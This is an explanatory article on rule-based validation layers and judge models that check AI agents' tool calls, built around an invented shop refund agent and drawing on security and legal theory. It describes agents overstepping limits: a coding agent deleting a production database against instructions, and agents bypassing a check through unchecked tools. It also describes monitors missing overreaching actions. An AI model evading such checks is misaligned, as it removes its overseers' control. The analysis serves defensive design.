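# Rule-based safety limits on AI agents' actions and the policies they encode

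## How rules check an agent's actions before they run

Rule-based safety limits are fixed conditions that a program checks before it lets an AI agent's action take effect. A limit might cap the size of a refund or restrict which addresses an agent can email. Organisations use these limits because agents now move money, change customer records and run code, often without a person reviewing each step, and they sometimes make mistakes.

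An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes agents as systems that can handle complex, multi-step tasks using large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots. A tool is an operation a developer makes available to the model, such as looking up an order or sending an email.

The model only produces text. When a task requires a tool, the model outputs a structured request, called a *tool call*, with the name of the tool and the values to use. Each value, such as an amount, a recipient or a file path, is a *parameter*. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". Usually, the developer's application reads the request, runs the operation and sends back the result, and the model then either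 requests another tool or finishes.

A *validation layer* is software outside the agent that allows or blocks each tool call before it runs. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) observed in *AEGIS* that most agent software passed the model's calls straight to execution with no such check, and that monitoring products recorded a harmful call only after the attempt.

Their own system intercepts a call, suspends the agent, extracts the text from the parameters, scans it for known dangerous patterns, and tests the call against the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person, who has five minutes to decide. An allowed call runs unchanged. If the call is blocked, the agent receives a refusal instead of a result, and can explain this to the user or try something else. The check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is very little compared with the one to thirty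 seconds a model commonly takes to respond.

Computer security has long used this design. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, describes its two main parts: an enforcement point, which intercepts the request and carries out the decision, and a decision point, which makes that decision by consulting the stored rules. Because the rules are separate from the application, an operator can change them without rewriting the agent. OpenAI's toolkit for agents includes checks on a tool call's parameters and a pause for human approval before an action with side effects. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls restrictions on single calls "call checks" and distinguishes them from methods that examine the history of calls or confine the process that carries out a call.

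### A refund rule

Consider an invented example, a customer-service agent for an online shop. The agent has the tool

`issue_refund(order_id, amount, account)`

whose parameters name the order, the sum in dollars and the account that receives the money. The validation layer applies one rule to this tool: amount at most 200 dollars.

A customer returns a 90-dollar lamp. The agent misplaces a decimal point and proposes a 900-dollar refund. The validation layer compares this amount with the 200-dollar limit and blocks the call.

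Another customer asks for a refund on an order that was never paid for because the card payment failed. The agent overlooks this and proposes a refund of 150 dollars. The call runs because the amount is below the 200-dollar limit, and the shop pays out money it never received. The validation layer worked correctly, but its rule checks only the refund amount, not the payment record.

A rule can check as little as one detail of an action. *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, shows developers how to build a refund tool whose only parameter is the amount. The developer then adds a rule that permits refunds under 1,000 dollars and tests it with two calls. The 500-dollar call passes and the 2,000-dollar call does not. A tutorial need not provide a complete refund policy, but the 500-dollar call would pass whatever the refund was for,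 because the tool has no parameter for the order.

### Required, written and encoded policies

Calling the 150-dollar refund a mistake means comparing the rule with what the shop wanted, which the shop may never have put into words. The *required policy* is what should be allowed and forbidden in each situation, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *written policy* is the document meant to state the required policy in ordinary language. The *encoded policy* is the set of executable rules that the validation layer applies. People can make mistakes both when they write down the required policy and when they turn the written policy into executable rules.

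Suppose the shop's written policy is "The service desk may refund up to 200 dollars." The manager wrote it for human clerks, who would check the payment record without being told to, so the manager left out that condition as too obvious to state. The rule "amount at most 200 dollars" is a faithful translation of the policy, so it omits the condition too.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the language AgentCore's users write their rules in, contains an example of the second kind of error. The stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule meant to enforce it permits only amounts less than 500, so the rule refuses a refund of exactly $500.

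That one-character slip affects one value, but other slips can disable a whole system. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written customer-service policies into rules. From the clause "authenticate the user before any action", the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. No conversation could get past that step. A human clerk would have understood what the clause meant, but a validation layer enforces the rule as written.

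Translation errors can also let through actions the author meant to block. For example, an operator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can forbid it to start helper agents on the Opus model. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rule compares the literal value in the call, so it blocks a call that uses the short name `opus` but not one that gives the model's full identifier.

All these cases share a structure, and a little notation makes it exact. Call the facts about the world that decide whether an action is acceptable the *state*; database records and earlier actions are typical parts of it. Let *R(s, a)* be the verdict of the required policy on action *a* in state *s*, and let *E(s, a)* be the verdict of the encoded policy. Each verdict is either allow or block. A *specification gap* is any case of an action in a state for which

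*E(s, a) ≠ R(s, a)*.

The definition adapts one that Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, gave for written policies.

The encoded policy can differ from the required policy in two ways. A *wrongly allowed action* is one that the encoded policy permits but the required policy forbids, like the 150-dollar refund on the unpaid order. A *wrongly blocked action* is one that the encoded policy forbids but the required policy permits. For example, if the shop charged a customer twice for a 240-dollar order, it would want the agent to refund the second payment immediately, but the rule would block the refund because it exceeds 200 dollars.

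| Proposed refund | State | Encoded policy | Required policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dollars | Paid order, item arrived broken | allow | allow | rightly allowed |
| 900 dollars | Paid order worth 90 dollars | block | block | rightly blocked |
| 150 dollars | Order never paid | allow | block | wrongly allowed |
| 240 dollars | Shop took a 240-dollar payment twice | block | allow | wrongly blocked |

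The customer in the last row will probably complain, and the shop will learn that its rule is too strict. The unpaid order is harder to notice because the conversation reads well, the customer is content, and the error appears only in the accounts. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) calls this kind of damage to a system's records "silent state corruption".

### Rules, prompts and judge models

A specification gap causes harm only when an agent proposes an action that falls within it. An agent that always checked the payment record would never propose the 150-dollar refund. Developers often tell agents to make such checks by putting the policy in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it begins.

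A prompt is a weak safeguard because nothing outside the model enforces it. Baracaldo calls this practice "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites, among other examples, a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Yu and colleagues tested an agent on a benchmark of simulated airline customer service, with the airline's policy in its prompt. Of the agent's 353 calls that tried to change a record, 66.3% broke the policy, or 36.8% on a looser reading of the clause about asking customers for confirmation. The agent ran on a small open model, Gemma 4 26B. The best current models would presumably do better, though the larger and older Llama 3.3 70B did worse, at 86.9%.

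When Yu and colleagues put a validation layer in front of the same tools, the share of violating calls from the Gemma agent fell to 2.6%. This is strong evidence that rules can prevent violations that prompts do not. It is weaker evidence that the rules were the right ones, because the researchers counted only violations of the clauses they had encoded for reference. A harmful call that no clause covered would not have been counted.

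Anthropic draws the same distinction for users of Claude Code. Instructions affect what the model tries to do, and permission rules, which the surrounding program enforces, determine what it can do. A rule that sets a limit of 200 will block a request for 900 even if the agent misreads the policy or follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. Baracaldo also recommends putting the policy in the prompt to guide the agent's plans, and objects only to treating the prompt as enforcement.

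An alternative to rules is a *judge model*, a second language model that reads the proposed call, usually with some of the conversation, and decides whether the call should run. Like a rule, the judge sits outside the agent, but it can take into account things that nobody listed in advance.

Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a judge of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the case of a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent finds old branches on a remote server and tries to delete a batch of them. The judge is meant to block this because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A fixed rule against deleting remote branches would also block the command, but it would do so even if the user had asked for exactly that. In the refund example,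 a judge that could read the order record might detect the failed payment even if no one had written a rule about payments.

Judges can be quite good at catching dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the judge blocked 89% of a set of dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid human testers, each shown one such command during a coding session, stopped 13.6%. The judge did less well in an earlier evaluation, where it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it, which is the kind of interpretive question a judge is meant to handle.

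Judge models can also give different answers to the same input, which rules easily avoid. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical material, with the model version fixed and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. Verdicts still changed between runs, at rates from 0.13% to 9.7% depending on the judge and the test. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found rates of 2.8% and 7.9% for two small OpenAI models, also at temperature zero. These judges evaluated written answers, so the numbers may not carry over to tool calls. But inconsistent verdicts could do more harm there. Ayyagari found that for the main judge the changes largely averaged out in a ranking built from many verdicts, whereas a validation layer gives only one verdict on each call, and a payment it wrongly approves goes through.

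A person can also inspect a rule before it runs. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes rule-based safeguards as auditable and predictable. One of its rules checks, before any money transfer, whether the recipient is a family member, and asks the user for confirmation if not. Readers who know how the software decides who counts as family can work out what will happen to a transfer to a stranger. Reading a judge model's prompt does not let them predict its next verdict with comparable certainty.

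A rule can have these advantages and still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents a rule-based checker for tool calls, states, "Determinism is not the same as correctness." The refund rule will pass a 150-dollar refund on an unpaid order every time, and a dishonest customer who discovers this can rely on it.

Some policies are hard to turn into rules at all. In Baracaldo's example, software can enforce a list of forbidden words exactly, but "prevent hateful speech" calls for a model's judgment. A shop that caps refunds at 200 dollars and also wants its agent to treat customers fairly has one policy of each kind, and it can use both methods together. Claude Code does this. Even in auto mode, it applies most of the user's fixed permission rules first, and a model then reviews many of the calls those rules leave undecided.

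## What a rule check guarantees and what it takes for granted

Suppose the online shop discovers the 150-dollar refund on the unpaid order and tightens its rule. The validation layer now permits a refund only if the amount is at most 200 dollars and the shop's payment record shows that the customer paid for the order. The new rule would have stopped that refund, but whether it makes the shop's refunds safe in general depends partly on things outside the rule.

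### The argument step by step

An action can be fine in one state and harmful in another, so a policy should permit or forbid pairs (*s*, *a*), where *s* is the state in which the agent proposes action *a*. Let *E* be the set of pairs that the encoded policy permits, and *R* the set that the required policy permits.

The argument depends on two conditions. *Complete mediation* means that every relevant action passes through the validation layer before it takes effect. *Faithful facts* means that the information the rules receive is true and complete for their purpose.

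If an action *a* takes effect in state *s*, then by complete mediation the validation layer must have allowed it. By faithful facts, the verdict the layer reached from its information is the same one the encoded policy gives for the real state, so the pair (*s*, *a*) belongs to *E*. This holds for every action that takes effect, so only actions in *E* run.

Nothing in the argument has yet mentioned what the shop wants. Let *A* be the set of pairs that the agent can reach: with the rules in force, the system can get into state *s*, and the agent can then propose *a*. Every action that runs lies in both *A* and *E*. The shop is therefore safe from unacceptable actions if

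*A* ∩ *E* ⊆ *R*,

which means that every pair the agent can reach and the rules permit is also one that the shop would permit. If even one such pair lies outside *R*, the agent can propose the action, the validation layer will allow it, and the harm follows.

The wrongly allowed actions are the pairs in *E* that are not in *R*, written *E* ∖ *R*, and the wrongly blocked actions are those in *R* that are not in *E*, written *R* ∖ *E*.

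The table below applies the tightened rule to eight proposed refunds. The shop wants to return only money that a customer has paid and is still owed, and only to the account it came from.

| Proposed refund | Situation | In *E*? | In *R*? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 dollars | Customer paid; parcel never arrived | yes | yes | rightly allowed |
| 2,000 dollars | Customer paid 20 dollars; item arrived broken | no | no | rightly blocked |
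| 150 dollars | Customer never paid | no | no | rightly blocked |
| 240 dollars | Shop took a 240-dollar payment twice | no | yes | wrongly blocked |
| 60 dollars | Customer paid, but already got the money back yesterday | yes | no | wrongly allowed |
| 120 dollars | Customer paid and returned the item; agent enters a stranger's account | yes | no | wrongly allowed |
| 170 dollars | Customer never paid, but the payment record shows a payment | no | no | runs, because the facts are false |
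| 900 dollars | Customer paid 90 dollars; agent uses a second payment tool that has no check | no | no | runs, because nothing checks it |

The shop can stop the 60-dollar and 120-dollar refunds by adding conditions about earlier refunds and about the account. The rule already forbids the 170-dollar and 900-dollar refunds, so better conditions would not stop them. The shop has to correct its payment records to stop the 170-dollar refund and put the second payment tool behind the validation layer to stop the 900-dollar one.

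A rule can fail because it uses too few facts or because the facts it uses are false, and the two are easy to confuse. The shop's original rule used only the amount, so it allowed a refund on an unpaid order even though the amount was accurate. The tightened rule also uses the payment record, but it allows the 170-dollar refund because that record is wrong. Facts can also go out of date between the check and the action. If two copies of the agent handle the same complaint at the same moment, each check may find no earlier refund, and the customer gets the money twice.

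*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) attaches the same two conditions to the guarantee for its own monitor.

The saying that rules are "only as good as the specification" is therefore correct as an upper bound, because even when both conditions hold, the check does not protect against actions in *E* ∖ *R*. But a good specification is not enough, since a shop whose rule matched its wishes perfectly (*E* = *R*) would still pay out the 170 dollars and the 900 dollars.

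The bound applies to what the check guarantees, and actual results can be better. If the agent never proposes the 60-dollar refund, that pair falls outside *A*, but the shop then relies on the agent rather than the check. Nobody can list in advance everything a language model might propose, so a cautious designer assumes that *A* contains every call the tools accept.

The last step of the argument is close to a definition, since a program that enforces rules enforces only those rules. The argument is still useful because it separates three causes of failure, each with its own remedy, where the shop would otherwise see only money leaving its account. We cannot work out from definitions how many harmful actions real rules let through.

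In *ToolGuardian*'experiments, a checker with fully specified rules classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. The same checker performed substantially worse without its rules about combinations of tools and unexpected effects. In a separate test of which tools to admit, evidence from the tools' source code exposed more risky behaviour but also led the system to reject more harmless tools. Both tests were small, but they suggest that better information does not make up for poor rules.

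### The reference monitor

The two conditions predate today's AI agents by about fifty years. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but worried that a malicious user would write a program to access secret files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's work on this problem. The panel based its plan on the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

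Anderson set three requirements for such a mechanism: it must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. The second requirement later became known as complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made it one of their design principles and required a check on every access to every object.

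GCOS III, an operating system of the time, did not meet Anderson's requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write data the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many for anyone to analyse completely.

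A general-purpose tool can create the same problem. Suppose the validation layer checks every call to `issue_refund`, but the agent also has a tool that runs any program it writes. The agent could write a program that requests a refund from the payment company directly, and the refund rule would not apply. An agent that looks for another route after a refusal may find this one.

Anderson also listed the assumptions behind the reference monitor. The system must know at all times who each user is, the hardware must work, and other measures must protect the terminals and communication lines. If a thief logs in with an officer's password, the monitor will correctly apply the officer's permissions to the wrong person. This is an early example of a rule check that depends on accurate information.

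The panel said less about whether the permissions themselves were right, since these came from what Anderson calls "an external authority". The Air Force had an elaborate system of classified documents and cleared personnel, so much of the policy it needed was already written down. A shop that deploys a refund agent usually has much less of its policy in writing.

### What a monitor can enforce

A reference monitor can enforce only some policies. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which ones can be enforced by a mechanism that watches a program run and stops it just before a step that would break the policy. Such a mechanism can use a record of everything the program has done so far, but has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

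Schneider represents a run as a sequence of steps, σ, and *ok*(σ) means that the policy accepts the run. A monitor checks one run at a time, so the policy must be a test that each run passes or fails independently of other runs. A system complies with the policy exactly when *ok*(σ) holds for every run σ it can produce.

The monitor also cannot rely on later steps to put things right. If the policy rejects the run so far, τ, it must reject every continuation of it:

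if not *ok*(τ), then not *ok*(τσ) for every σ.

Under the policy "a confirmation email follows every refund", a run does not comply just after a refund, but it will as soon as the agent sends the email. The program might stop before then, so the monitor can guarantee that no run ends in violation only by blocking the refund.

Finally, the monitor must be able to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. If σ[..*i*] stands for the first *i* steps of σ, then

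if not *ok*(σ), then not *ok*(σ[..*i*]) for some *i*.

Policies that meet all these requirements are *safety properties*, which require that some identifiable bad thing never happens. The term is technical, and a safety property can be pointless or even harmful. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

Many useful rules are safety properties, including some that depend on history. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file. Similarly, the shop can forbid a second refund on the same order if its validation layer records the first.

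Schneider's monitor ends the whole run, whereas a validation layer usually blocks one call and lets the agent continue. Schneider found that letting a monitor notify the program instead of stopping it does not increase the range of policies the monitor can enforce.

Requirements that something must eventually happen fall outside the class. Suppose the shop wants every customer who is owed a refund to receive one. No run reaches a point where it has definitely broken this requirement, because the refund might still be the next step. In Schneider's similar example from electronic commerce, a monitor can restrict what a seller does after a customer pays, but it cannot guarantee that the seller provides the service, because the seller can stop.

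A rule with a deadline, such as "Every refund arrives within five days", is a safety property, since a run has clearly broken it once the fifth day has passed without a refund. But the monitor cannot enforce the deadline by stopping the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Schneider notes that a limit counted in program steps would be enforceable, because the count stops when the program stops, but such a limit would not help a customer who is waiting for money.

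Requirements about what a message reveals fall outside the class for a different reason. To check one, the monitor would have to compare the actual run with one that never took place. Suppose the shop keeps a list of suspected fraudsters and wants its agent to give no hint of who is on it. The agent writes to a customer, "Your refund will take ten days." This message is a leak if the agent would have promised three days to someone who was not on the list, and harmless if it would have written the same thing to anyone.

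In practice, designers enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the agent from writing to any customer after it has read the list. This prevents such leaks but also blocks many harmless messages.

These cases also limit the earlier argument. The set *R* contains verdicts on single actions in single states, and a state includes only what is true now and what has happened so far. *R* therefore cannot include a duty to pay refunds eventually or a ban on revealing who is on the list. Even with a perfect choice of *E*, such requirements would need another mechanism, such as a daily report of unpaid refunds.

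Schneider also states that the argument holds only if the monitor's input is "correct and complete" and the program cannot interfere with the monitor. The rule's author has to define the banned action fully as well. A ban on sending messages, for example, works only if the rule's definition of "send" includes every way of sending one, and some of these may be hard to find.

### Why rules miss their purpose

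Anderson and Schneider start from a policy that someone has already chosen. Legal philosophers have studied the earlier step of turning a purpose into a general rule, and their work helps explain why *E* and *R* seldom match.

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation that stands in for a purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive because it bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly, and under-inclusive because it allows some adults who do not. Schauer's other example is a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule, which wrongly blocks a well-behaved guide dog and, taken literally, wrongly allows bears and pigs.

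The double payment and the unpaid order showed that the 200-dollar limit has both faults. It has them because the size of a refund is only a rough sign of how much harm a mistake could do.

A waiter might admit the guide dog anyway, because the rule's purpose does not apply to it. On Schauer's account, the waiter is treating the rule as a rule of thumb. A true rule is *entrenched*, meaning that people follow it even when it defeats its own purpose. Schauer places most human decisions between these extremes. A validation layer is at the entrenched end, because its program contains the $200 limit but not the reason for it.

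The layer is like a police officer in another of Schauer's examples, who may fine drivers for going faster than 55 miles per hour. The officer has to find out how fast each car was going, but has no say in what the limit should be or who deserves an exception. An officer told to "ensure safe driving" would also have to decide what counts as safe.

A rule can fit some cases badly without being a bad rule. According to DeCew's review of Schauer's book on rules, Schauer does not regard over-inclusive and under-inclusive rules as defective. A case that fits badly is a reason to ask whether to keep the rule or revise it. The shop could reasonably keep its 200-dollar limit and let a member of staff handle double payments.

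The shop could also add conditions until the rule fits better. In *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) argues that adding conditions has no natural end. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart calls this uncertainty about whether a general word covers a borderline case *open texture*.

Hart's first reason is that people who make rules cannot foresee every combination of circumstances. The second is that their aims are incomplete. Suppose a child brings an electric toy car into the park. The people who banned vehicles had decided that peace and quiet was worth giving up cars. They had never considered whether it was also worth giving up children's toys, and that question has no answer until someone considers it and chooses.

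The definition of the required policy assumes a verdict for every action in every state, but for some cases a verdict may not exist yet. If a customer paid with loyalty points that the shop has since abolished, the manager may have no view yet on what the refund should be. The encoded policy will still give a verdict. A judge can recognise that a case is unclear, whereas a program with a simple allow-or-block rule handles it in the same way as an easy one. Hart criticises legal systems that fix the meaning of their terms too rigidly, because they settle future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". Anyone who writes an executable rule has to settle cases this way to some degree.

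A rule can give the wrong result even in a case it clearly covers. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses an example from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's reply to Hart, in which patriots want to mount a military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is in perfect working order and is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. Similarly, if an engineer tries out a 5,000-dollar refund on a test copy of the shop's system, the amount is clearly over the limit, but no money moves.

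Hart thought that rules work well where one feature of an action matters so much that few other circumstances could change the verdict. The law can forbid killing, for example, because the exceptions are few and fairly simple to describe. A rule against emailing customers' card numbers to strangers may be almost as straightforward. Refunds are harder to govern by rule, because the right decision depends on many facts about the order, the customer and the payment.

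In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply a related idea from law and economics to AI by comparing a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. Contracts almost always leave things out. Even a promise that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars, doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas turn out to be rotten.

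Some gaps in contracts arise because the drafters cannot think of everything, or because covering every case would cost too much. Others arise because a court could not verify the relevant facts, or because the parties prefer to settle some matters later, when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar causes for errors in reward functions, and call the errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

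Their paper is about rewards, but the same causes affect the rules in a validation layer. The shop's manager has limited time and imagination, and some relevant facts are not in any database, such as whether a lamp broke in the post or in the customer's kitchen.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because people fill the gaps in. In one of the paper's examples, a worker's contract pays for each box carried across a room and does not mention vases. When a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, knowing that an employer or a court would treat breaking it as a fault. A robot whose reward depends only on the boxes knocks the vase over. The shop's manager relied on the human clerks to have the same kind of understanding as the worker.

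Agents built on today's language models can often infer such unstated terms, so they propose harmful actions less often. The validation layer still enforces only the terms that someone wrote down, and it isn't always obvious which terms to write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that if the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, nobody will care about the vase.

### Forbidding everything unlisted

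If nobody can list every harmful action, a designer could list the acceptable ones and forbid everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this approach under the name "fail-safe defaults". It works well against actions nobody considered. If the shop connects a new payment tool to the validation layer, the agent cannot use it until someone writes a rule permitting it. A forgotten case then leads to a refusal, which the shop is more likely to hear about than a mistaken payment.

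Listing the permitted actions does not close the specification gap, because each entry on the list is itself a general rule, and as Schauer writes, "There are no rules for particulars." The shop's tightened rule, for example, permits refunds of up to 200 dollars on paid orders and forbids all others. It still allows the second 60-dollar refund, because that refund meets the description.

The shop can keep adding conditions, but each one is likely to block some legitimate refunds as well. Schneider notes that making a policy stricter never breaks a safety property, and that the strictest policy permits nothing. If *E* is empty, the agent makes no wrong refunds, but it also makes none of the refunds that customers are owed.

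For a shop, wrongly blocked actions mean angry customers and lost business. In other settings, they can be as harmful as wrongly allowed ones. If an agent orders medicines for a hospital ward, patients can suffer when it orders the wrong drug or when a rule stops it from ordering the right one.

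## Deciding in advance which actions are unsafe or unreasonable

The online shop learned that its refund rule was too weak when it refunded 150 dollars on an order nobody had paid for. Safety engineers try to find such faults earlier by listing what the system must not do, and in which circumstances, before anyone writes a rule. Their methods were developed for chemical plants and aircraft, but they work on a tool such as `issue_refund` with few changes.

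### Two reasons to stop an action

An action is *unsafe* in a given state if it leads to a harm that someone has named. An action is *unreasonable* if its values are implausible for the task, the user or the history. A 900-dollar refund for a 90-dollar lamp is both. The 150-dollar refund on the unpaid order was unsafe but looked ordinary, since shops often make refunds of that size. An 1,800-dollar refund would look implausible in a shop that mostly sells single lamps, but it is correct if a hotel has just returned twenty of them.

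To show that a refund is unsafe, the shop needs to explain how the payment would cause harm and give facts that support the explanation in this case, such as an empty payment record. It doesn't matter how often this happens. To show that a refund is unreasonable, the shop needs something to compare it with, such as what the customer asked for, the price of the order, or the sums it usually pays back. Staff can supply some of this evidence, and a system such as ActGov can learn rules from records of past behaviour.

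This kind of comparison can only raise suspicion, so an unreasonable value is usually a reason to ask a person before paying. Past records also can't establish what is unsafe, because if the shop's clerks had been refunding unpaid orders for years, those refunds would look normal.

Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, draws a related distinction for software between *coarse* errors, which are wrong values that the receiving program can detect, and *subtle* errors, which it cannot. A sensor reading outside the possible range is coarse, and a wrong reading inside the range is subtle. Pumfrey lists no coarse errors for a yes-or-no value, because both answers are always possible. An account number is similar, because a stranger's account is as valid as the customer's. A range check therefore catches only coarse errors, and which errors are coarse depends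 on the information the checking program has. A refund of 900 dollars for the lamp is a coarse error if the program has the lamp's price, and a subtle one if it has only the information that some refunds are large.

### From losses to hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out which actions are unsafe. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) presents it as a response to accidents in which no part of the system has broken. In one example, a car rental company in coastal Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When a ferry carried the cars with their engines off, the device disabled them as designed, and nobody could drive them ashore. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

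The analysis starts with *losses*. A loss involves something that the people with a stake in the system value, and that they are not willing to lose. Leveson and Thomas include deaths and damaged aircraft, but also leaked information and dissatisfied customers, so "unsafe" in this method covers far more than physical danger. Their usual procedure is to ask each group what it values and turn each answer into a loss. The shop might begin with two:

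- L1: The shop loses money it was entitled to keep.
- L2: A customer goes without money the shop owes.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. At a nuclear power plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, whereas the direction of the wind is not, because the engineers can do nothing about the wind. The shop cannot control whether a stranger who receives a refund by mistake will send it back. It can control whether the stranger receives it. Its hazards might be:

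- H1: The shop has paid out more on an order than it owes the customer. (L1)
- H2: A refund has gone to an account other than the one that paid. (L1, L2)
- H3: The shop owes a refund and has not paid it within five days. (L2)

Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the list of hazards is supposed to define that word. Someone writing rules from the hazard "The agent issues an unsafe refund" would not know which refunds are unsafe. A written policy against "inappropriate refunds" has the same defect.

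### Four ways a refund can be unsafe

The analysts next draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back. In the shop, the manager controls the agent through the written policy, and the agent controls payments through `issue_refund`. A command from a controller is a *control action*, so a tool call is one. According to Leveson and Thomas, a control action can be unsafe in four ways:

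1. The controller does not give it when it is needed.
2. The controller gives it when it should not, or with the wrong values.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long.

Each entry must state the context that makes the action unsafe, because an action such as a refund is harmful only in some contexts. The context must describe the actual situation, not the agent's beliefs. For example, a proper entry is "the agent refunds an order that the customer never paid for". Writing "the agent refunds an order that it wrongly thinks the customer paid for" would mix the unsafe action with one of its possible causes. An entry stays on the list even if an existing safeguard might catch the problem. An accountant may notice a double refund at the end of the month, but the analysis must cover the worst case, in which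 the accountant misses it.

To get from an unsafe action to a constraint, the analyst simply inverts it. The table does this for refunds.

| Way | Unsafe refund | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The shop owes the customer money, and the agent issues no refund (H3) | The agent must issue every refund the shop owes within five days |
| Given | The customer never paid (H1) | The agent must not refund an order without a payment |
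| Given | An earlier refund already returned the money (H1) | Refunds on an order must not add up to more than the shop owes |
| Given, too much | The amount is more than the shop owes (H1) | The amount must not exceed the sum owed |
| Given, too little | The amount is less than the shop owes (H3) | The amount must not fall short of the sum owed |
| Given, wrong target | The account is not the one that paid (H2) | The refund must go to the account that paid |
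| Too early | The customer has not yet sent the goods back (H1) | The agent must wait until the warehouse has the goods |
| Too late | The customer's bank has already reversed the payment (H1) | The agent must not refund a payment that the bank has reversed |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply to a single payment | None |

The last row is empty because the fourth way applies only to actions with a duration, such as pressing a brake, and a refund is over as soon as the shop has made it. If the agent also had a tool that paid an unhappy customer 10 dollars a month, the row would need an entry for payments that continue after the agreed period. If the agent keeps repeating the refund call because the payment service is slow to respond, the third row covers it, since each repeat is a new refund on money already returned.

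Leveson and Thomas state that the four ways are provably complete, but that claim covers only the headings, not what an analyst writes under them. An analyst who doesn't know that banks can reverse card payments will fill in the "too late" row with something else or leave it blank, and nothing in the method will expose the omission. The method also doesn't set numerical thresholds. In the handbook's aircraft example, the brakes must engage within "TBD seconds" of touchdown, and the number has to be chosen separately.

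The final step is to ask why each unsafe action might occur. In the handbook's example, an automatic braking system fails to brake during a landing because the anti-skid mechanism briefly brings the measured wheel speed to zero, and the controller treats the aircraft as stopped. Similarly, the shop's payment service could make a refund but its confirmation could get lost, so the agent treats the refund as failed and issues another. If the validation layer gets its record of earlier refunds only from the same confirmations, its rule against double refunds will not block the second one. Designers can therefore use this step to look for possible failures of faithful facts or complete mediation before anyone relies on the rules.

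### How much of the list one limit covers

The shop's original rule, which limits refunds to 200 dollars, covers only part of one row in the table. It blocks a 900-dollar refund for the lamp and allows a 190-dollar one. It usefully caps the shop's loss on any single mistaken payment. But seven of the eight unsafe refunds in the table can happen at amounts well below 200 dollars, and one of those seven involves no tool call that a limit could check.

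The limit can also cause that last one. When it blocks the 240-dollar refund to the customer whom the shop charged twice, it moves the shop towards H3. Thomas (2018), the handbook's co-author, describes a similar case with much worse results, the landing of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw in September 1993. Reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, so the software blocked it until sensors indicated that the plane was on the ground. The conditions included a weight of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots. The plane came down one side first in a crosswind, and its wheels slid over the wet runway. The reverse thrusters did not deploy for nine seconds, when the plane was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. The software had done what its designers specified, and Airbus afterwards lowered the weight threshold from 6.3 tons to 2.

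Safety rules sometimes fail because of what their designers chose to measure. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident collection *What Went Wrong?*, describes an industrial site whose supply of firefighting water was normally under high pressure. A low-pressure alarm was meant to sound if the supply failed. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm stayed silent. The designers wanted to know whether water was available, but they measured pressure, which usually accompanied it. Similarly, the size of a refund is only loosely related to whether the shop owes the money.

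### Guide words

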